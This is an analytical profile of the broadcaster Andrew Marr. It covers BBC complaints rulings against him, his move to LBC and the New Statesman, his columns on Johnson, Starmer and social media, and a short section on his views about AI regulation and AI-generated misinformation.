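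The number of complaints is a poor guide to how serious a fault is. The BBC (2020) logged 1,067 complaints that Marr's programme of 24 May 2020 was biased against the government or Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's adviser, who was accused of breaking lockdown rules. Two days later, an edition of Newsnight on the same affair drew 23,674 complaints after people had posted online invitations to complain, as the BBC (2020) noted in its next report.

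The BBC's audience services department answers complaints first. A viewer who is still dissatisfied can go to the Executive Complaints Unit, which investigates whether a programme broke the BBC's editorial standards and publishes its findings. The unit ruled against Marr over two broadcasts, in April 2018 and December 2019.

On 8 April 2018, while discussing a chemical attack in Syria, Marr said that "lots of Palestinian kids" were also "being killed" by Israeli forces. Jonathan Sacerdoti, a broadcast journalist, could find no evidence for this and complained. Forsdick's *Andrew Marr breached BBC editorial guidelines* quoted the reply from Fraser Steel, head of the BBC's complaints unit. The programme's makers had pointed to five younger people reported killed since the start of the year. Steel added that Israeli forces had injured many children in the week before the broadcast and killed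 several in the weeks after it. But he found no evidence that "lots" had been killed by the time Marr spoke, and ruled that the remark "risked misleading audiences on a material point".

Steel rejected Sacerdoti's other complaint, that Marr had equated the deaths with the gassing of Syrian civilians, because Marr had clearly moved on to a new subject. A BBC spokesperson said only that the unit had partly upheld the complaint and that the BBC noted its feedback.

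The second ruling concerned an interview with Johnson on 1 December 2019, eleven days before a general election. Two days earlier Usman Khan, a convicted terrorist, had killed two people near London Bridge. Khan had served half of a 16-year sentence for his part in a bomb plot. Taylor's *Sunday shows round-up* describes Marr asking why the Conservatives had not changed the early-release policy they inherited from Labour.

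The unit found that Marr had misled viewers in two ways. He had said that the government had done nothing since 2010 to tighten the sentencing rules for terrorism, when it had lengthened the minimum time before release. He had also implied that Johnson could have kept Khan in prison, which would have required a law that applied to sentences already imposed.

Griffin (2019) reported in *Boris Johnson's Andrew Marr interview prompts so many complaints* that the BBC's website had begun directing people to a way to complain about Marr's interview with Johnson. Many viewers who complained thought Marr had let Johnson make false claims unchallenged, while others thought he had been unfair to Johnson. The interview drew more complaints than any other item in the BBC's election coverage, according to Baynes (2019) in *BBC general election coverage draws more complaints from Tory supporters than Labour*.

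The unit did not accept either charge. The BBC (2020) recorded that the unit rejected complaints of bias in the interview: six in late February, six in early March, six in late March, two in early April and one in early May. In late May or early June it rejected a complaint that Marr had failed to hold the government to account. Both of the rulings against him were therefore about factual errors, not bias.

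In a third case, the BBC apologised without a ruling from the unit. In October 2019, Marr accused Priti Patel, the home secretary, of laughing as he read out a list of industries worried about Brexit. After 222 complaints, the BBC accepted that this was her natural expression. The unit later rejected a separate complaint that the programme had edited the footage unfairly.

Johnson's government had been threatening the licence fee, the annual charge on households that pays for most of the BBC. Marr told Press Gazette that when a government makes such threats, an interviewer's instinct is to be tougher on ministers to show that the threats have not worked, "and that too is a form of bias". To counter this, he went back before each interview to what viewers most wanted to know from that guest. He conducted the last of these interviews in December 2021, having decided that he wanted to give his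 own opinions again.

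## From the BBC to LBC and the New Statesman, since 2021

### Leaving the BBC

On 19 November 2021 Marr announced that he was leaving the BBC to "get my own voice back". He had hinted at this in May, when he said publicly that losing his own voice was the most frustrating part of working there. He was partway through a two-year contract.

He gave Press Gazette a fuller explanation the following January, when he was 62. He missed the newspapers of his early career, where "you could say anything you liked" and then had to live with the consequences. He also worried about going stale. He said younger people at the BBC were desperate for his seat, and he didn't want to be "a bed blocker", a hospital patient who is well enough to leave but still occupies a bed. When he phoned Tim Davie, the director-general, to resign, Davie seemed surprised but, Marr hoped, "not overly distressed".

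Marr probably left the BBC mainly because he wanted to speak freely. His new jobs at LBC and the New Statesman both paid him for his opinions, and neither was a step towards retirement. But he promised not to become "an apoplectically angry, partisan, ranting voice".

Asked in this interview how left-wing he still was, Marr answered "Not very" and called himself a centrist social democrat. Social democrats accept a market economy but want taxes, public services and workers' rights to make it fairer. The label suits most of what he has written since. He has praised investment in clean energy and better treatment of gig workers, and thinks Britain still suffers from its "terrible Brexit deal". He has also written that the state failed to control migration or keep the streets safe.

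Press Gazette asked whether critics of the BBC would use Marr's move to a left-leaning magazine against his old employer. Marr doubted it, because "Andrew Marr outside the BBC is still Andrew Marr" and people knew who he was. This defence was slightly awkward because it suggested that viewers already knew his politics, which an impartial presenter is supposed to keep private.

### LBC and Classic FM

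Marr signed with Global, which owns LBC and Classic FM. LBC's presenters can give their own opinions on politics. Ofcom, the broadcasting regulator, allows this as long as other views get an adequate hearing.

*Tonight with Andrew Marr* began on 7 March 2022 in the 6pm to 7pm slot, Monday to Thursday. Global's launch announcement, *Tonight With Andrew Marr*, called it "opinion-led" and promised interviews and Marr's analysis of the day's main stories. Global also showed the programme live on its streaming app, and Marr agreed to write a regular column for LBC's website. His Sunday interviews had often supplied Monday's headlines, but at 6pm on a weekday he was usually responding to news that had already broken.

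The programme's executive editor, Rob Burley, had run the BBC's live political programmes, including Marr's, and its programme editor, Matt Harris, came from the BBC's Newsnight. Marr still warned that anyone wanting "bland, safe, wearily predictable journalism" should look elsewhere.

LBC had 3.2 million weekly listeners when Marr joined. By the first quarter of 2026 it had a record 3.6 million, according to Global's *Record-breaking audience for LBC* (2026). These figures count everyone who listened to the station at any point in the week, so Marr's own audience is smaller. Global reported that another LBC presenter, James O'Brien, had more than 1.5 million listeners. It credited the station's growth to O'Brien, Nick Ferrari's breakfast programme and a busy period of international news, and did not mention Marr.

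The agreement also gave Marr a programme on Classic FM, Global's classical music station, which had 4.4 million weekly listeners in early 2026. Marr paints and has exhibited his work. He published *A Short Book about Painting* in 2017 and became a trustee of the National Gallery in 2024.

### Three titles at the New Statesman

The New Statesman hired Marr as chief political commentator to write a weekly column and longer cover stories and to appear on podcasts. Ponsford (2021) reported the appointment on 1 December in *Andrew Marr signs for The New Statesman as chief political commentator*. Larger publications had also wanted him. Jason Cowley, then the magazine's editor, said he felt for the first time like a football manager with money to spend on transfers.

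Marr called the New Statesman "in some ways my spiritual home", referring more to its writers than its politics. He named H. G. Wells, George Orwell and Christopher Hitchens, and said he had learned how to think by reading Hitchens and others there.

When he started in early 2022, Press Gazette described him as "political editor and commentator". By May 2024 the New Statesman was calling him just its political editor. The change probably mattered less than it would have at a daily newspaper, since he was writing a signed weekly column either way.

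He gave up the post in October 2025, saying he had been "panting long enough on the hamster wheel of weekly parliamentary journalism". His successor was Ailbhe Rea, a former political correspondent at the magazine who had since worked for Politico and Bloomberg (Roush, 2025, *Rea departs Bloomberg to become New Statesman political editor*). Marr became editor at large, a senior contributor who does not run a department.

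In June 2026 the New Statesman's author page still listed Marr as editor at large and host of *Tonight with Andrew Marr*. That month he published at least eight articles in the magazine, most of them about who should lead the Labour Party.

### From Johnson to Starmer

Marr's first cover story in the new job was headlined "Why Boris Johnson is beyond saving". Johnson was then trying to survive the scandal over lockdown parties in Downing Street. A few days earlier, Marr had refused to tell Press Gazette whether Johnson was honest or competent, saying he was giving an interview about journalism, not writing a column. But he had already said it was hard to imagine anyone temperamentally less suited to leading a country through the pandemic.

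Johnson announced his resignation that July. Marr later wrote that the story was "personal" because the parties took place at the time of his father's funeral, which lockdown rules had kept small and outdoors. As a BBC presenter he would have had to keep that out of his work, but as a columnist he could write about it and let readers decide how much it had affected his judgement.

He was much warmer towards Keir Starmer, the Labour leader who became prime minister in July 2024, but he did not write as a cheerleader. In *What Keir Starmer can learn from John Smith*, which he published before the election, he warned Labour against complacency and told it to beware of the voters of Middle England. (Smith led Labour from 1992 until his death in 1994, when the party was also well ahead in the polls.)

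In his last column as political editor, *I thought Labour would fix everything. I was wrong* (2025), Marr explained what had attracted him to Starmer. He had seen a "public-spirited, faintly puritanical, undeniably serious figure" whose colleagues talked sensibly about infrastructure and growth. After Johnson, Liz Truss and Rishi Sunak, it seemed that "grown-ups" might be in charge.

The headline overstates his mistake. In the column he admits only to a "faint prickle of optimism", and recalls that almost everyone knew the Conservatives had left large gaps in future departmental budgets. He had overestimated how much competence would achieve. He thought Labour had underestimated the rising welfare bill, the "sheer incompetence of much of the state" and the pressure of immigration on housing. After small scandals over free spectacles, clothes and concert tickets, the government could no longer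 claim to be more virtuous than the last one.

Marr listed things Labour had done well, among them breakfast clubs for poorer children and a decent tariff deal with Donald Trump. But he thought voters remembered little of it, partly because Labour had announced more than it had done. He considered Starmer a "managerial leader" at a time that called for "eloquence, fire and argument".

One poll had put Labour at 15 per cent, just behind the Greens. Marr expected Reform UK, Nigel Farage's right-wing party, to form the next government unless something substantial changed. He called it "grossly complacent" of some in Labour to believe that voters would choose Starmer if the alternative was Farage. He predicted that Farage would point to the Greens' policies on borders, drugs and tax to frighten people away from a Labour-led coalition, much as the Conservatives had once used the Scottish nationalists.

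Marr tends to start an argument with what ministers are telling him, add some history and a forecast, then consider whether he is exaggerating. Here he reported that ministers kept telling him to calm down because the election was more than three years away. That was true, he replied, but "with every day and week that passes, it is obviously a little less true".

### Starmer's fall

In November 2025 Marr opened *Is this the end of Labour?* with an imaginary scene in which somebody has thrown the prime minister out of a Downing Street window and his colleagues are quietly celebrating. A crisis came early in 2026 over Peter Mandelson, the ambassador to Washington. Starmer had appointed him knowing that he had stayed friends with Jeffrey Epstein after Epstein's conviction for child sex offences. In an LBC column, *We've entered the final stage of the Starmer premiership*, Marr admitted that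 he had always liked Starmer, but wrote, "I really see no way back." He thought Starmer might still last until the summer, which proved about right.

On 18 June Andy Burnham, the mayor of Greater Manchester, stood for Parliament in a by-election at Makerfield so that he could challenge for the leadership. Before the result came in, Marr wrote *Why Keir Starmer deserves your sympathy* (2026). Marr argued that Starmer had arrived as "an administrator, a process man" in a country that needed a leader willing to force through unpopular decisions. He thought even Blair or Thatcher would have struggled with what followed.

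Most of the column was advice for the next prime minister. He thought the first job was to strengthen the centre of government, with a chancellor who could reassure Britain's creditors and an inner cabinet of the "biggest characters" that would meet almost continuously. He said the government should then pick a few things it could visibly fix, starting with defence. He also wanted Labour's backbench MPs to help make policy. He called for a quick commission on voting reform and replacing the House of Lords, which he thought might lead to an agreement with the Liberal Democrats.

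Marr had long supported electoral reform and a new upper chamber. But although he had distrusted Whitehall as a columnist in 1995, he now found the centre of government "scarily weak".

Burnham won. The next day, in *Only Keir Starmer can take Labour's hope away now* (2026), Marr urged Starmer to arrange an orderly handover and spare the country a summer leadership contest. Two days later he published *Keir Starmer* (2026), a "political obituary" in which he compared Starmer to a man who arrives at a party in a dinner jacket, with a bottle of wine, and finds an orgy. Marr wrote that Starmer was solitary and guarded in a trade for gregarious people that runs on personal relationships and treachery.

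Marr had admired much the same qualities. By 2026, the seriousness that had looked like a corrective to Johnson in 2024 explained why Starmer had failed. Marr more or less admitted this when he wrote that he and many others had hoped an administrator "might be enough".

The conservative press was harsher. The Week's *Was 'lame' Keir Starmer destined to fail?* set Marr's obituary beside an article by Ameer Kotecha in The Spectator, who said there was "something lame" about Starmer and that his reputation for competence had not survived office. On the left, a reader named Holly objected in a comment on Marr's column of 17 June that Starmer had made his own choices. She wrote that he had listened to the most factional people in his party and copied Reform, even though most of the voters Labour lost had gone to the Greens, the Liberal Democrats and Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalists.

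Holly had a point, because Marr blamed the state of the country and Starmer's temperament, and neither explains Mandelson's appointment as ambassador. A few months earlier, Marr himself had complained of "too many misjudgments".

In October 2025 Marr responded to criticism from media colleagues on both left and right on the New Statesman's podcast *The Politics Show*. In his column that week he wrote that political journalists need not be "bitterly critical or slavishly deferential" towards a governing party, and that there was a "sweet spot" between the two. That describes his tone well enough, but the harder question for his critics was whether liking Starmer had made him slow to see the trouble coming, and he had already said that he was wrong on this.

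### Phones and the press

In *Did the iPhone destroy British politics?*, published on 24 June 2026, Marr called Starmer's resignation speech "almost perfect", apart from a phrase about Labour having been "morally bankrupt" under Jeremy Corbyn. Britain had gone through seven prime ministers since Apple launched the iPhone in 2007, compared with three in the previous 28 years. Marr attributed part of this turnover to the meeting of "attack-dog social media with open and easily influenced parliaments". MPs can remove a prime minister between elections, and they see how angry people are on their phones all day.

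Of the seven, the theory best fits Johnson and Starmer, whose own MPs turned on them, though both had given those MPs other reasons to do so. It fits less well for Gordon Brown and Sunak, who lost general elections, and David Cameron, who resigned after losing a referendum. Marr claimed only that social media was "part of the story".

He had written about social media at greater length a year earlier in *Far-right memes are poisoning British politics* (2025), arguing that anonymous accounts were spreading short, well-made videos designed to make people hate Muslims, Jews or migrants while Westminster paid little attention. Downing Street still worried about front pages, which Marr compared to "fighting drone swarms with muskets". He told politicians to spend more time on Instagram, TikTok and X and learn to make memes. He also suggested scrapping the contempt of court rules, which restrict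 what people can publish about a trial, so that nobody could claim the authorities were hiding the truth.

Marr used the printing press to show what new media can do, writing that it gave Europe Luther's 95 Theses and "eventually" the Thirty Years' War. But that war began a century after the Theses, so the example is weak evidence of what phones will do to the next election. He was more persuasive when he refused to blame everything on algorithms or Russian agents. He wrote that the videos worked because people were already anxious about migration and their own prospects.

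Burnham, who was prime minister by late July 2026, did much of what Marr had recommended. He mostly avoided television interviews and press conferences and put out short films made by his own team. In *The Prime Minister against the mainstream media* (2026), Marr admitted uneasily that this was working. Burnham's films had taken over television's old role of showing viewers what a politician was really like. If a party could win an election without newspapers or broadcasters, Marr asked, what was the point of so many political journalists? He acknowledged a "personal edge" to the question.

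Marr made an exception for scoops, which he said nobody could ignore, but he could also have included interviews, which are hard to replace too. The prime minister's staff can make a film about him, but they will never use it to ask him why he has changed his mind since last year. Marr asked politicians questions like that on Sundays for 16 years.

### Artificial intelligence

AI is a small subject in Marr's work. He spoke about it most directly on LBC on 29 March 2023, the day the government published its plan for light-touch AI regulation. Elon Musk and other technology leaders had just warned that AI could endanger civilisation. Marr called the plan "one of the most unhappily timed announcements in modern British political history", according to Samuel's *Is govt's AI regulations reveal the worst-timed announcement in British political history?*. He said the government was trying to "woo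 overseas money" when it was time to think about what AI would do to the human species.

He sounded less alarmed that July, when he interviewed Tony Blair for *Tony Blair* (2023). Blair considered AI the biggest change facing government, but Marr argued that climate change was a bigger issue. Marr wondered whether Blair's closeness to the large technology companies led him to overstate the merits of their products. Blair wanted schools to store data on every pupil's tests, assessments and interactions, and police to make much more use of DNA. Marr wrote that many people would find these ideas disturbing.

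His 2025 column on memes contains his most specific argument about AI. The makers of early viral videos had to pay actors, and some hired aircraft interiors to film passengers fighting. With AI, amateurs could make a realistic false story "almost from scratch", and Marr expected this to get easier as the software improved. Yet Starmer's government saw AI as the main solution to most of its problems. Marr thought this media revolution differed from earlier ones because the state was embracing as its "saviour" the technology that was disrupting it.

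When he stepped down as political editor, Marr said he wanted to write more about human fragility in an age of "immature yet hugely powerful technologies". He has since mentioned AI mainly in passing. In June 2026 he listed its effect on employment among the blows to Britain after the 2024 election, alongside Trump and a falling birth rate. A month later, after seeing a Matisse exhibition in Paris, he told readers to forget about AI spectacles, because smartphones already came between people and the things they had travelled to see. Visitors were photographing the original art for Matisse's book *Jazz*, which anyone can buy in reproduction, and walking on without looking at the scissor marks.
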